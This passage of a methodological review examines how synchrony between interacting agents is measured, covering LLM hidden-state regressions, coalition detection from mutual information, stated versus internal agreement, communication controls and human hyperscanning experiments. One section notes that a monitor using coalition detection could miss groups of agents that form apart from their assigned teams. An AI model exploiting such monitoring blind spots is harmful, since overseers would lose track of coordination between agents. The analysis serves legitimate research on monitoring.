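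The researchers repeated this for every combination of layers. For each layer *l* of A, they kept the highest *R*² for any layer of B, replaced it with zero if it was negative, and averaged over A's *L* layers:

SyncR2(A→B) = (1/*L*) Σ max(0, best *R*²(*l*)).

The final score, SyncR2, is the average of SyncR2(A→B) and SyncR2(B→A). A speaks first in each round, so A's states predict B's in the same round, and B's predict A's in the next round.

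The study used three Mistral and three Llama models, which form 21 pairs, counting each model paired with a copy of itself. The models have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so none is a current leading model. SyncR2 was 0.46 for two copies of Mistral-7B v0.2, 0.55 for Mistral-7B v0.2 with Llama-3-8B, and 0.75 for two copies of Llama-3-8B.

Two controls gave lower scores. In the first, a passive reader received the same background and conversation as one of the agents but no instruction to play a part or reply. In the second, the regression's target was the partner's state one or more rounds later than usual. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the score depends on real social engagement and timing, not merely on shared context.

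### Do the controls exclude shared input?

The two models read almost the same text. When B replies, its prompt contains every message that A had read, plus A's latest message, and otherwise differs only in the characters' private information. People in conversation also share their words. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to record both partners in free conversations and found that speaking and understanding rely on highly overlapping patterns in the brain's language areas.

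In language models of this kind, the weights and context fully determine the hidden state, apart from rounding. A's hidden state can therefore affect B's only by changing the text that B receives, and any relation between their states must come from their weights and from what their contexts have in common. The models can influence each other through the conversation, since each wrote half of it, but the score doesn't separate this influence from the effects of the scenario and other shared background.

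The comparison with the passive reader cannot separate them either. The researchers saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. If the passive reader had received the participant's exact prompt, including the instruction to reply, it would have had the same hidden states and the same score, so the drop must come from the difference in prompts. An instruction to reply may cause the model to gather more information about the conversation at the last token, which would make that state a better predictor of the partner's state. This would happen even if nobody ever used the model's reply.

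The time lag has a different weakness. When the researchers compared A's state with B's state a round later, B had also read that round's messages. The longer the lag, the more the texts the two agents had read differed, just as shifting one film viewer's recording compares responses to different scenes. The drop in the score shows that a fixed similarity between the models can't fully explain the result, but a shared transcript that changes from round to round still could.

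The same scenario can also appear in both the training and the test data, with different characters. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues kept all samples from one conversation on the same side of the split. In an extra check, they did the same for pairs of characters, which hardly changed the scores, but they did not do this for scenarios. If a random 80% of the tasks go into the training data, more than 99% of the test tasks will share a scenario with a training task. The regression can then learn what hidden states look like when characters haggle over a sofa and use this to predict the states in another conversation about the sofa. Testing only on scenarios that are absent from the training data would prevent this.

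Shared text causes the same difficulty in another experiment. The researchers told agents to name their emotion before each message, and hid these labels from the partner. They could predict the partner's previous and next emotions from one agent's hidden state better than chance. They see this as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel. But the messages probably expressed the emotions, and someone who has read an insult can often guess that the reply will be angry. The result suggests that the model's hidden states contain information about emotions in the conversation, but a model that only read the conversation might also have this information.

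Synchrony was also higher between closer characters, such as romantic partners, than between strangers. This may be because the prompts of close characters share more background. *R*² also depends on how varied the test conversations are, because it compares the prediction error with the total variation. Romantic partners could therefore score higher with errors of the same size if their conversations varied more.

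### Choices that raise or lower the score

Taking the best layer biases SyncR2 upwards, because the researchers chose that layer using the same test data that they used for the score. Suppose 32 target layers all have a true *R*² of zero, and their estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 estimates will average about 0.04. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. The researchers could avoid it by choosing the layer using separate data.

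Setting negative values to zero has a similar effect. If half the layers have an *R*² of 0.1 and half have −0.1, their average is zero, but after this step it is 0.05. The controls used the same procedure, so these biases alone can't explain why the conversations scored higher, but they make the size of the score hard to interpret.

The regression can also exaggerate a drop. Most of these models have 4,096 numbers in each layer's hidden state, so the regression fit 4,096 weights for each number it predicted, from only 5,200 samples. Without the penalty, a regression of this size multiplies the unexplained share of the variance by about 5,200 / (5,200 − 4,096), or 4.7, on new data. If the best possible weights would explain 90% of the variance, the test *R*² would be 1 − 4.7 × 0.1, or 0.53, and if they would explain 80%, it would be 0.06.

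A fairly small change in the relation between the hidden states could therefore make SyncR2 fall sharply. The penalty on large weights reduces this effect by an amount that depends on the scale of the hidden states, so the example shows only what is possible. But some evidence suggests that the problem did occur. When the researchers kept the negative values, some pairs scored below −30, which means that the predictions had more than 30 times the squared error of guessing the average. A control score near zero therefore does not show that the hidden states were unrelated, because the regression may have failed.

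### Synchrony and social performance

The researchers also asked whether more synchronized pairs did better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the conversations on seven criteria, including whether the characters achieved their goals and behaved believably. The correlations between SyncR2 and performance were very high, and most stayed high when the researchers controlled for each of two general abilities:

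| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correlation with performance | Controlling for instruction-following | Controlling for long-context reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mistral models | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral and Llama | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Two Llama models | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Among Llama pairs, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.27 when the researchers controlled for how well the models follow instructions. A model that stays in its role and follows the required format may produce both better conversations and more predictable hidden states. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that the correlations remained significant after the controls. By the usual formula, however, a partial correlation of 0.27 across six pairs has a *p*-value of about 0.66, and the Mistral value of 0.81 has a *p*-value of about 0.10.

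Even these *p*-values are too low because the pairs are not independent. The six Llama pairs come from only three models. If each model contributes a fixed amount to its pairs' synchrony and another fixed amount to their performance, regardless of its partner, the correlation across the six pairs equals the correlation across the three models. With three independent models, a correlation of 0.88 has a *p*-value of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.99 has one of 0.09. Newer models tended to have both higher synchrony and better performance, so general progress between 2023 and 2024 could have produced much of the pattern.

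### The missing comparison across runs

The study did not re-pair agents from different runs, although its three seeds per task would allow this. The method follows the general rules for re-pairing agents:

1. Take the three runs of one task with the same models and characters.
2. Match A's states in one run with B's states in another, round by round. Two of the six possible matchings separate all the real partners.
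3. Leave out A's first state. A has not yet read any messages, and the seed affects only the choice of tokens, so this state is the same in all three runs.
4. Fit new regressions to the re-paired data, with the same search for the best layer, and keep whole scenarios out of the training data.
5. Compare the scores of the real and re-paired agents.

Re-paired agents would have the same weights, scenario, characters and goals as real partners, but would have read different conversations. If real pairs scored 0.75 and re-paired ones 0.70, most of the synchrony would come from the shared set-up, and at most 0.05 from the partners' own conversation. If re-paired agents scored only 0.20, the conversation would matter much more.

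The comparison would separate the effects of the set-up from those of the conversation, which neither of the study's own controls does. But even a large difference would not show that SyncR2 measures mutual influence, because real partners have read the same messages, and two models that only read those messages could also have similar hidden states.

### Finding groups from hidden states

With more than two agents, researchers can also ask which ones belong together. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of each pair of agents, then look for the best way to divide the agents into two groups. They define a coalition as a group of agents whose hidden states are more closely related to each other than to those of the remaining agents.

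A good division leaves little mutual information between the groups. To avoid simply cutting off one weakly connected agent, the method approximately minimises

*c*/*v*₁ + *c*/*v*₂,

where *c* is the total mutual information between the groups, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the totals for all the connections of each group's members. Suppose Alice and Bob share 3 units, Carol and Dave share 3, and all other pairs share 1. Dividing Alice and Bob from Carol and Dave gives *c* = 4 and *v*₁ = *v*₂ = 10, so the total is 0.8. Dividing Alice and Carol from Bob and Dave gives *c* = 8 and a total of 1.6. The method would therefore choose the first division.

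In the main experiment, the 12 agents were small networks in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Each agent earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of its group and a bonus for matching its partner. The method separated one whole group from the other two in four of five repetitions, and recovered all six pairs in all five. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards dipped only briefly, but the hidden states showed the new groups in every repetition.

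As a negative control, the researchers divided 12 agents into three groups and trained each agent separately. Agents in the same group learned to imitate the same fixed rule, so they chose the same action 98.4% of the time when they received the same input. Grouping the agents by their actions recovered the three groups perfectly, although the agents had never affected each other.

The result for hidden states depended on the inputs. When each agent received its own random input, average mutual information was almost the same within and across the groups that the method found, with a ratio of 1.01. When all agents received the same input, the hidden states again showed three clear groups. This shows that a shared input can look like coupling.

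But the control does not show that the method can tell the two apart. Separately trained agents with independent inputs have independent hidden states, so there was no synchrony to detect. In the main experiment, all members of a group received the same target as an input, and partners shared another target. The agents exchanged no messages. The shared targets could produce the groups in the hidden states, and an agent that changed groups would also start to receive its new group's target. A fair comparison would need independent inputs in the main experiment too, and the groups might then disappear.

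Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information cannot distinguish direct influence from common input, and they recommend using the method to flag possible groups for closer inspection. That use is reasonable, but the experiments do not establish the claim that the method measures "genuine information-flow coupling".

They also tested the method on a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, though not on interacting agents. They gave the model short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden states at the four names as if they belonged to four agents. When the texts described two teams, the method found the teams in all five sets of 200 texts, but mutual information was only about 9% higher within teams than across them.

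When the texts named teams but described people working across them, the detected groups matched the team names in all five sets. Without team names, the groups matched the described work. A monitor using this method on real agents might therefore report the teams named in their prompts and miss a different group that had formed in practice.

### Stated agreement and internal agreement

A model's output may express agreement with its partner while its hidden states still resemble those of a model that disagrees. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, October 2026) examined this in conversations between two copies of the same model, using Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. These models are recent but much less capable than the current leading ones.

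The two copies had opposing personas and discussed a choice between two options for ten rounds. Each reply ended with a decision, A or B, which the software removed before the partner saw the message, so the agents could influence each other only through their arguments. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from an agent's hidden state whether its decision matched the partner's latest one. Internal agreement is the hidden state's position along the classifier's learned direction.

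In single conversations, this measure was very noisy. On average, it switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and question set. A series of independent random numbers would do so about two thirds of the time. The models' stated decisions changed much less often.

The researchers found a clearer pattern when they averaged over many conversations. Stated agreement followed a simple rule in which the chance of agreeing depends only on whether the pair agreed in the previous round. If a disagreeing pair reaches agreement with probability *b*, and an agreeing pair falls out with probability *a*, then the share of pairs in agreement after *t* rounds is

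*p*(*t*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ).

With *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.05, for example, 20% agree after one round and 61% after five. The share eventually approaches 80%. The rule's predictions were off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a constant rate of agreement.

This curve mostly predicted average internal agreement. The fit used a formula with three adjustable numbers, which can match many pairs of smoothly rising curves, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence of a link. The researchers therefore retrained the classifier with shuffled labels. For Ministral, the fit fell from 0.67 to 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a flat line. With the original labels, the fit was below 0.5 in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

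Simhi and colleagues also conclude that models express agreement before their internal representations fully reflect it. After a model changed its decision to match its partner's, its hidden states still differed from those of models that had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three rounds but remained larger than expected by chance. Models also used more hedging phrases after changing their decision.

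The lag may have a simpler cause. When a model has just changed its decision, its context is full of its own arguments for the other option, unlike the context of a model that agreed from the start. The classifier is likely to pick up this difference, because the researchers trained it only on rounds before any model had changed its decision. Its examples of agreement and disagreement therefore all came from conversations that had begun that way. As the new agreement continues, the old arguments make up a smaller share of the context, so the hidden states would move towards the reference even if nothing like a private opinion were gradually changing to match the stated decision.

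Researchers could test this by giving a model a transcript with the same opposing arguments, but with another speaker making them and the model agreeing throughout. If the model's hidden states showed the same lag, the old arguments would be enough to explain the lag.

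## Removing or replacing the partner

Researchers make pseudo-pairs and surrogate data by rearranging records of completed interactions. They can also repeat the task while blocking the partner's messages, replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length, or replaying messages the partner wrote in an earlier session. These changes are easier to make with AI agents than with people, because a program delivers every message and can substitute another.

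### What each control can rule out

Suppose a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate over a car, and their offers move together. If the offers move together just as much when no messages get through, the shared task or coincidence is enough to explain the correlation. If the correlation weakens, neither can be the whole explanation. But removing the messages also shortens each agent's context, which may change its behaviour regardless of what the messages said. Replacing them with irrelevant messages of equal length removes the partner's content while preserving the amount and timing of the text.

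A recorded partner supplies real content but can't respond. If a researcher replays a seller's messages to a live buyer, the buyer can't influence the seller. Weaker synchrony than in the live negotiation suggests that the buyer normally does. Replaying the buyer's messages to a live seller tests whether the seller normally influences the buyer. If synchrony weakens in both tests, the influence probably goes both ways.

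| Control | Synchrony that can remain | What a fall in synchrony suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | Induced by the task or prompt, or coincidental | One-way or reciprocal influence, or an effect of receiving any text |
| Irrelevant messages | Induced (including by the extra text), or coincidental | One-way or reciprocal influence through the content of the messages |
| Recorded partner | Induced, coincidental, or one-way from the recorded agent | Influence of the live agent on its partner |

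Synchrony may also fall because the recording doesn't fit the new conversation. A recorded seller may reject an offer that the new buyer never made, and the buyer may react to the confusion. The recording comes from another session, so the agents no longer share that session's search results or random seed unless the researcher reproduces them. The passive reader in the SOTOPIA study is a related control that receives the messages but doesn't reply.

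### People with live and recorded partners

The best-known experiment with a recorded partner is Murray and Trevarthen's study of mothers with babies about two months old. *A Minimal Turing Test* (Barone, Bedia and Gomila, 2020) describes how each mother and baby saw each other over a live video link, which the researchers later replaced with a replay of the mother. Her expressions were the same, but they no longer responded to the baby. The babies looked puzzled, became upset and made less eye contact. This suggests that the mother's responsiveness mattered, but tiredness may also have contributed, because the replay had to come after the live session.

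Koike, Sumiya and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes Eye Contact Special?*, adapted this design to fMRI. Pairs of strangers lay in two scanners and looked into each other's eyes over a video link. The video was live in some 20-second blocks and 20 seconds late in others, and the screen was blank in the rest. The researchers told participants that all the video was live, and excluded the one pair out of 17 that noticed the delay.

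The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in one person's blinking the other person's earlier blinks explained. This influence was greater with live video than with delayed video, even when the researchers compared each viewer's blinks with those of the delayed face on the screen. But it was not significantly greater with live video than with a blank screen (*p* = 0.16 before correction for multiple comparisons). The recorded-partner control therefore supported coupling, but the no-communication control did not. The delayed video may also have differed from the live video in content, because the delay was as long as a block. It mostly showed the partner during the previous block, when they might have been looking at a blank screen.

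Brain activity in a visual area was also more synchronized between partners during live video than during delayed video. The standard test gave *p*-values of 0.001 and 0.007 for the two sides of the brain, but a permutation test gave 0.23 and 0.29. The analysis also compared the two people's activity at the same moment. With delayed video, a response to the partner's face would come 20 seconds after the partner's activity, so this analysis would not detect one-way influence either. Even a reliable difference therefore would not have shown that the influence was reciprocal.

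*Real-Time Eye-to-Eye Contact...* (Noah, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used fNIRS with 15 pairs. Partners sat across a table from each other and followed the same sound cues to look alternately at each other's eyes and at a small light. In the control condition, each person followed the same schedule while looking at a prerecorded face. Coherence in the angular gyrus, near the back of the brain's side surface, was higher with the live partner for rhythms with periods of 15 to 25 seconds (*p* < 0.01). After re-pairing, coherence did not differ between the two conditions.

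The video in this study gave participants something to look at without letting them communicate, since neither partner saw the other, live or recorded. The result is evidence against the schedule and the sight of a moving face as full explanations, but one-way influence could produce it as well as reciprocal influence. The result is also weaker than the first *p*-value suggests, because the analysis covered 14 brain regions, and when Noah and colleagues randomly swapped the condition labels for half of the participants, 3.7% of the swaps gave a similarly significant result.

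People often can't tell whether a partner is live, even when their behaviour depends on it. *Embodiment of intersubjective time* describes an experiment in which two people moved along an invisible line and felt a touch whenever they crossed either their partner or a lure that copied the partner's movements but did not respond to touch. People couldn't tell which was which, but they met the partner much more often than the lure. When two partners crossed, both felt it and turned back towards each other, whereas the lure carried on.

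Barone and colleagues point out that a passive participant would receive the same pattern of signals from a recorded human as from a live one. Only a participant who acts and waits for a reaction can discover the difference. In an earlier experiment they review, 4 of 10 pairs learned to do this after dozens of trials, by taking turns and signalling.

### Ghost partners

Researchers had paired artificial agents with recorded partners before language models became widespread. In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) simulated pairs of mobile agents, each with a two-neuron brain, that could sense each other's sounds. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selected and altered the agents to maximise neural entropy, which is high when the neurons' activity is spread evenly over many states. Agents that evolved together reached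 higher entropy than agents that evolved alone, but their entropy fell when they interacted with a "ghost", a replay of a partner's earlier behaviour.

This loss might mean that complex activity needs a responsive partner, or only that the agents had never met an unresponsive one. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020), in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction*, separated these explanations by evolving some agents with a ghost from the start. They also gave each agent a third neuron. Agents that evolved with a ghost had significantly higher neural entropy than those that evolved with a live partner, so complex input was enough without a responsive partner, but their movements were less complex. Agents that evolved alone, without any input, had the least complex movements.

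The similarity between the two agents' movements did not differ significantly whether the partner was live, a ghost introduced after evolution or a ghost present throughout. The study had about ten runs per condition, so it could have missed a moderate difference. A ghost can also produce as much similarity as a live partner if the live agent simply follows it.

Suppose two agents negotiate a price. The seller opens at $900 and the buyer at $700, and in each round both move a tenth of the way towards the other's offer, so they converge on $800. A researcher then replays the seller's offers to a new buyer who opens at $500. The recorded offers still move towards $800, and the buyer follows. A live seller would have come down further, and the two would have met at $700. Both negotiations end in agreement, so a score for final agreement could not distinguish a recorded seller from a live one.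 The seller's last offer could, because only a live seller's offer depends on how the new buyer opened.

The replay also has to differ from the original session. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues started the live agent at a new angle because it would otherwise have repeated its earlier movements exactly. A language model that received the same messages with the same settings and seed would usually repeat its replies, so the recorded partner's messages would still match them, even if the two agents had influenced each other throughout the original session. Researchers should therefore give the live agent a new seed or a different opening position.

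### BOUNDARY_SYNC

In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) applied the no-communication and irrelevant-message controls to language models. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist, assessed gender stereotypes about jobs. In each of ten rounds, every agent distributed probability over five categories, such as neutral and biased against women. From the fifth round, each agent's prompt contained its own earlier answer, the average answer of the other agents, and an instruction on how to weight the two, typically 60% to 40%.

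The study measured how far each agent's new answer, *q*, had moved from its previous answer, *p*. If the agent had received the others' average, *p* was the blended answer that combined the two. The distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2.

It is 0 if the answers are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. The Coupling Amplification Factor (CAF) compares the average change with and without communication:

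CAF = average JSD in the condition / average JSD among isolated agents.

Liu interprets values below 1 as a sign that the agents become more alike, and values above 1 as a sign that they become less alike.

| Text condition, GPT-4o | Agents | CAF |
|---|---|---|
| Peer answers | 5 | 0.803 |
| No messages | 5 | 0.978 |
| Irrelevant text | 5 | 1.082 |
| Peer answers | 3 | 1.143 |

The first two conditions had 30 runs each, and the 95% interval for peer answers was 0.740 to 0.873. The irrelevant text came from Wikipedia and was as long as the peer information it replaced. Liu concludes that peer answers, not just any extra text, made the agents more alike. The average includes the first four rounds, when the agents saw no peer answers. Assuming no effect in those rounds, the ratio in the other six was about 0.67.

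The controls are sensible, but the measure compares each agent's answers with its own earlier answers, not with the other agent's. Suppose one agent always assigns 90% and 10% to two categories, and the other always assigns 10% and 90%. Neither changes, so the CAF is 0, which would suggest complete convergence even though they disagree. If both agents instead switch together between these two answers every round, they always agree, but each has a JSD of 0.53 per round.

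The prompt also contained the blended answer used as the starting point for the measurement, so an agent that copied its numbers would score 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a CAF of only 0.034, and Liu attributes this mainly to copying, because the model had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off.

The study needed a self-only control, in which each agent receives its own earlier answer and the weighting instruction but nothing from the other agents. This would separate the effect of the other agents from the effect of seeing one's own answer. Liu acknowledges that the control is missing and that the reported reduction is therefore an upper limit on the social effect. The irrelevant-text condition could serve as this control only if its prompts still contained the agent's own earlier answer.

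A smaller comparison of the agents with each other provides better evidence. In ten runs, the similarity between agents' answers was above 0.97 when they received peer answers and 0.55 to 0.81 when they did not, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions. Agents with different personas would not have become this similar by repeating their own answers.

Another problem is that the isolated baseline had three agents, while the main condition had five. This makes little difference to the main result, because five agents without messages changed almost as much as three. With the five-agent control as the baseline, the CAF for peer answers is 0.816. But when three agents received peer answers, the CAF rose to 1.143. The study gives no interval for this value, but the reported averages and standard deviations suggest that the increase is too large to be due to chance.

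A value above 1 shows only that agents moved further from their blended answers, so it doesn't establish Liu's conclusion that small groups diversify and larger ones converge. The average of two other agents' answers is usually more extreme than the average of four, so it may pull the blended answer further from an agent's own view. The agent then moves further when it returns to that view, whether or not the agents are becoming more different from each other.

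The study reports the same reversal for agents that assessed images, but the result depends on the baseline. Three agents with images and peer answers had a CAF of 1.056 when compared with isolated agents without images. The CAF fell to 0.834 when the baseline was agents that saw the images but received no messages, because the images themselves had made answers more changeable.

Coupling also left no trace once the messages stopped. In ten runs with a different set of categories, the average change was 0.046 in rounds with peer answers and 0.116 in rounds without, and it did not drift over time. Switching a channel on and off within one run is a good design because each group acts as its own control. But if an agent receives no record of earlier messages, removing the current one leaves it with no messages to draw on. An agent that keeps its whole conversation in context might behave differently.

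Irrelevant text can also lower the CAF below 1. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the CAF was 0.391 with peer answers and 0.886 with irrelevant text. Liu classifies the second result as no effect, but its 95% interval of 0.815 to 0.957 excludes 1. Some of the fall with peer answers may therefore come from receiving any text at all.

### The Contagion Tensor

A related paper, *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026), uses the name CAF for a different ratio, which uses the distance from each agent's answer to a uniform distribution, where every category has the same probability. This doesn't compare agents with each other either. Two agents that are certain of their answers are both far from uniform, whether those answers are the same or opposite.

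The paper therefore adds a between-agent ratio, which is the average JSD between pairs of communicating agents divided by the same average for isolated agents. In simulations without language models, this ratio was 0.94 to 1.02 for three text conditions, so communication hardly changed how different the agents were. The distance-from-uniform ratio for the same conditions was 0.80 to 0.88, which Liu had described as convergence. But a second table lists the between-agent ratio for these conditions as 0.67 to 0.76. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so we can't tell from the simulations how much the agents converged.

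In tests with real language models, agents with identical personas had distance-from-uniform ratios of 0.998 to 1.025 when they exchanged text. With different personas, the ratio fell to 0.880. Liu concludes that diverse personas drive convergence, but the software may have produced this pattern. At every third step, it moved each agent's answer 30% of the way towards the group average. If two agents answer 90%/10% and 10%/90%, this step changes their answers to 78%/22% and 22%/78%, closer to each other and to uniform. If both answer 90%/10%, nothing changes. If the score used these adjusted answers, the ratio would fall for diverse agents even if no model had read a message.

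The paper also shows how a no-communication control can expose a false effect. Simulated agents that assessed images had distance-from-uniform ratios of 1.36 to 1.43, which looked like coupling. Without communication, the ratios were 1.48 to 1.55, so communication can't have been the cause. The simulator was adding a disturbance to every answer about an image. When Liu switched it off, the ratios for communicating agents fell below 1.

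GPT-4o-mini with images then scored 1.717, which Liu presents as the framework's first positive discovery with a real model. The baseline was again isolated agents without images, so a group that saw the images but could not communicate might have scored the same.

### Agents that explore a house in silence

Agents that exchange no messages can still become alike by exploring the same place. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) had language models control a robot and a humanoid in simulated houses. The two started in different rooms and had to do household tasks together, such as moving objects to a shelf. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

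The researchers recorded which rooms, furniture and objects each agent had seen, and measured overlap as the number of things both had seen divided by the number at least one had seen. For silent agents, the overlap was 0.92 at the end. Someone who had observed only talking agents might have attributed an overlap this large to their conversation.

With dialogue, the overlap in what the agents had seen was lower, at 0.65 to 0.75, because dialogue helped them to split up. When both agents chose an action at the same time, silent agents chose the same action on the same object 94% of the time, compared with 1.5% for agents using the standard form of dialogue. Coupling can therefore reduce similarity, and a test for increases alone would miss it. In this case, the division of labour did not improve the results. Silent agents completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 53% for agents using standard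 dialogue.

To measure what dialogue added, the researchers counted what each agent had heard about from its partner as well as what it had seen. The overlap between the two agents' "beliefs", counted this way, was 0.51 to 0.63. That was 0.05 to 0.15 lower than the overlap in what they had seen, depending on the form of dialogue. But neither agent had seen 60% to 69% of the things mentioned in messages. Most of these were apparently inventions, though some may have been real objects that the agents hadn't found yet. When the researchers excluded them, dialogue raised the overlap by 0.06 to 0.19.

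The scoring rules largely determine the direction of both changes. Suppose each agent has seen eight objects, and six of these are the same. They have seen ten different objects between them, so the overlap is 6/10, or 0.60. If A tells B about an object that only A has seen, they now share seven, and the overlap rises to 7/10. If A mentions an object that doesn't exist, the rules add it to B's beliefs but not to A's, so the overlap falls to 6/11, or 0.55. Mentioning an object that the sender has seen never lowers the score. Mentioning one that neither agent has seen lowers it, whether the object is real or invented, unless each agent mentions it to the other.

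The results therefore show that the messages contained many invented objects and some useful information, but not whether the receiver believed or used either. If both agents act as if an invented object exists, the score goes down even though their beliefs have become more alike.

Silent agents can still affect each other through the house, because an agent that moves a cup changes what the other can find. Feedback played a similar role in Riedl's guessing game, which had no messages. To remove this influence too, researchers could put each silent agent in its own copy of the house. The difference between the results in separate and shared houses would then show how much the agents affect each other without talking.

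### Agents on a circle

Another way to disconnect agents is to let them observe each other but stop their actions from having any effect. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle, each drifting at its own slow speed. At every step, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Its position then changed according to

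*x*(next) = *x*(now) + *ω* + *K* × *f*,

where *ω* is its natural drift, *f* is 1, 0 or −1 depending on its choice, and *K* is the strength of the coupling. Nobody told the agents to synchronize.

The same positions appeared in one of three descriptions. The first gave six summary numbers, called moments. The other two were histograms of the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. One labelled the sections by their centres and the other by their boundaries.

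When *K* was zero, all three descriptions led to exactly the same movements from the same starting positions, because the choices were multiplied by zero and only the drift remained. This confirms that the software treated the three conditions equally, but doesn't show whether the models' choices differed. The runs with *K* at zero also provide a baseline for the agents' positions. Without coupling, the fastest and slowest agents drift 10 radians apart over 100 steps, about one and a half laps, so they can't stay together by chance.

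With *K* at 0.15, whether a group locked together depended on the description. A group counted as locked if the average of 17 arrows, each pointing from the centre of the circle to one agent, had a length of at least 0.9 at the end of the run. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents locked in all six runs with either histogram and in none with moments, while GPT-5.4-mini groups locked in all six runs with moments and in none with the histograms. At a weaker coupling of 0.08, Claude groups locked in no runs with moments, two with the histogram labelled by centres and five with the one labelled by boundaries.

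All of these agents could read the others' positions and act on them. A researcher who tested Claude only with moments might have concluded that its agents don't synchronize, but they did when given a different description of the same positions. A null result therefore applies only to the combination of model and channel format that was tested.

The study also shows that irrelevant messages are a problem because they can change a model's choices. The researchers showed GPT-5.4-mini 48 fixed sets of positions, always with the same six numbers, and added irrelevant text to some prompts. They measured the change in its choices on a scale from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for no overlap. The added text changed the choices by 0.414 on average, more than the average difference of 0.344 between the three original descriptions. Repeating the same prompts changed them by only 0.069.

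An irrelevant message can therefore have a strong effect of its own. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, the Wikipedia text may have distracted the agents, causing the increase to 1.082. If so, some of the gap between 0.803 and 1.082 comes from the distraction rather than the peers. Researchers could check this by using several kinds of replacement text, including messages on the same subject from agents in another run. If the result depends on the replacement, the irrelevant message is not a neutral baseline.

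## Changing one agent and measuring the other

Blocking or replacing messages changes everything one agent receives from another. Researchers can also let the interaction continue and change only one part of it, such as one brain's rhythm or the content of a single message. Some neuroscientists think only such experiments can show whether synchrony between brains has any effect.

### The case for stimulating several brains

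*Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can* (Novembre and Iannetti, 2021) contrasts two views of synchrony. Synchrony may be a mechanism. Brains take in information rhythmically, so matching two people's rhythms could help information pass between them. Or it may be an epiphenomenon, a by-product of seeing, hearing and doing the same things that has no effect on the interaction.

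Both views predict that synchrony will accompany successful interaction, so recordings alone can't show which is right. Novembre and Iannetti compare the problem to finding out how an electronic device works. If a pattern of current always comes before a light turns on, the two are related, but someone has to change the current to learn whether it causes the light to turn on.

Novembre and Iannetti propose multi-brain stimulation, in which researchers vary synchrony and measure the interaction, rather than varying the interaction and measuring synchrony as in ordinary hyperscanning. They call it "the only validated empirical approach" for separating the two views.

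In *Beyond correlation versus causation*, Moreau and Dumas (2021) agree that stimulation is promising but argue that well-designed hyperscanning experiments, recordings of single brains and computer simulations can also provide causal explanations of synchrony. An experiment that Varlet and Richardson (2026) review in *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony* supports this view. It used a music box that let researchers separate players' movements from the sounds they produced. Attention to the shared sound, measured within each brain, was a better predictor of how well partners kept time than synchrony between their brains. This result is still a correlation, but it favours one causal explanation over another.

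*Directionality of Interpersonal Neural Influence in Functional Near‐Infrared Spectroscopy Hyperscanning* describes another possible intervention, hyperfeedback, in which people receive feedback based on a measure such as their synchrony and try to change it together. But if they succeed by breathing or moving alike, the experiment changes their breathing or movement as well as their synchrony.

### A rhythm for two tappers

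Transcranial alternating current stimulation passes a weak, rhythmic current through the scalp to influence the brain's rhythms. In *Interpersonal synchrony enhanced through 20 Hz phase-coupled dual brain stimulation*, Novembre, Knoblich and colleagues (2017) applied it to both members of 30 pairs. The partners sat in separate soundproof booths, waited about three seconds and then tried to tap together twice a second. They could hear each other's taps but not see each other.

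Both participants received current over the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, at 2, 10 or 20 hertz. The two currents were either in phase, peaking together, or in anti-phase, with one peaking when the other was at its lowest. In a sham condition, the current stopped after two seconds.

In-phase stimulation at 20 hertz brought the first four taps closer together than anti-phase stimulation (*p* < 0.001) or sham stimulation (*p* = 0.003). It had no detectable effect on the next four taps. At 2 and 10 hertz, the phase made no significant difference. The tests treated the 60 participants as independent, although both members of a pair contributed to the same synchrony. If the two members' scores contained identical information, the *p*-values would rise to about 0.02 and 0.03.

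Novembre and colleagues also re-paired participants across sessions to form pseudo-pairs. Every trial had started at the same point in the 20-hertz cycle, so the currents were aligned just as well in pseudo-pairs as in real pairs. In-phase stimulation did not bring the pseudo-pairs' taps closer together, and they conclude that it helps only people who are tapping with each other.

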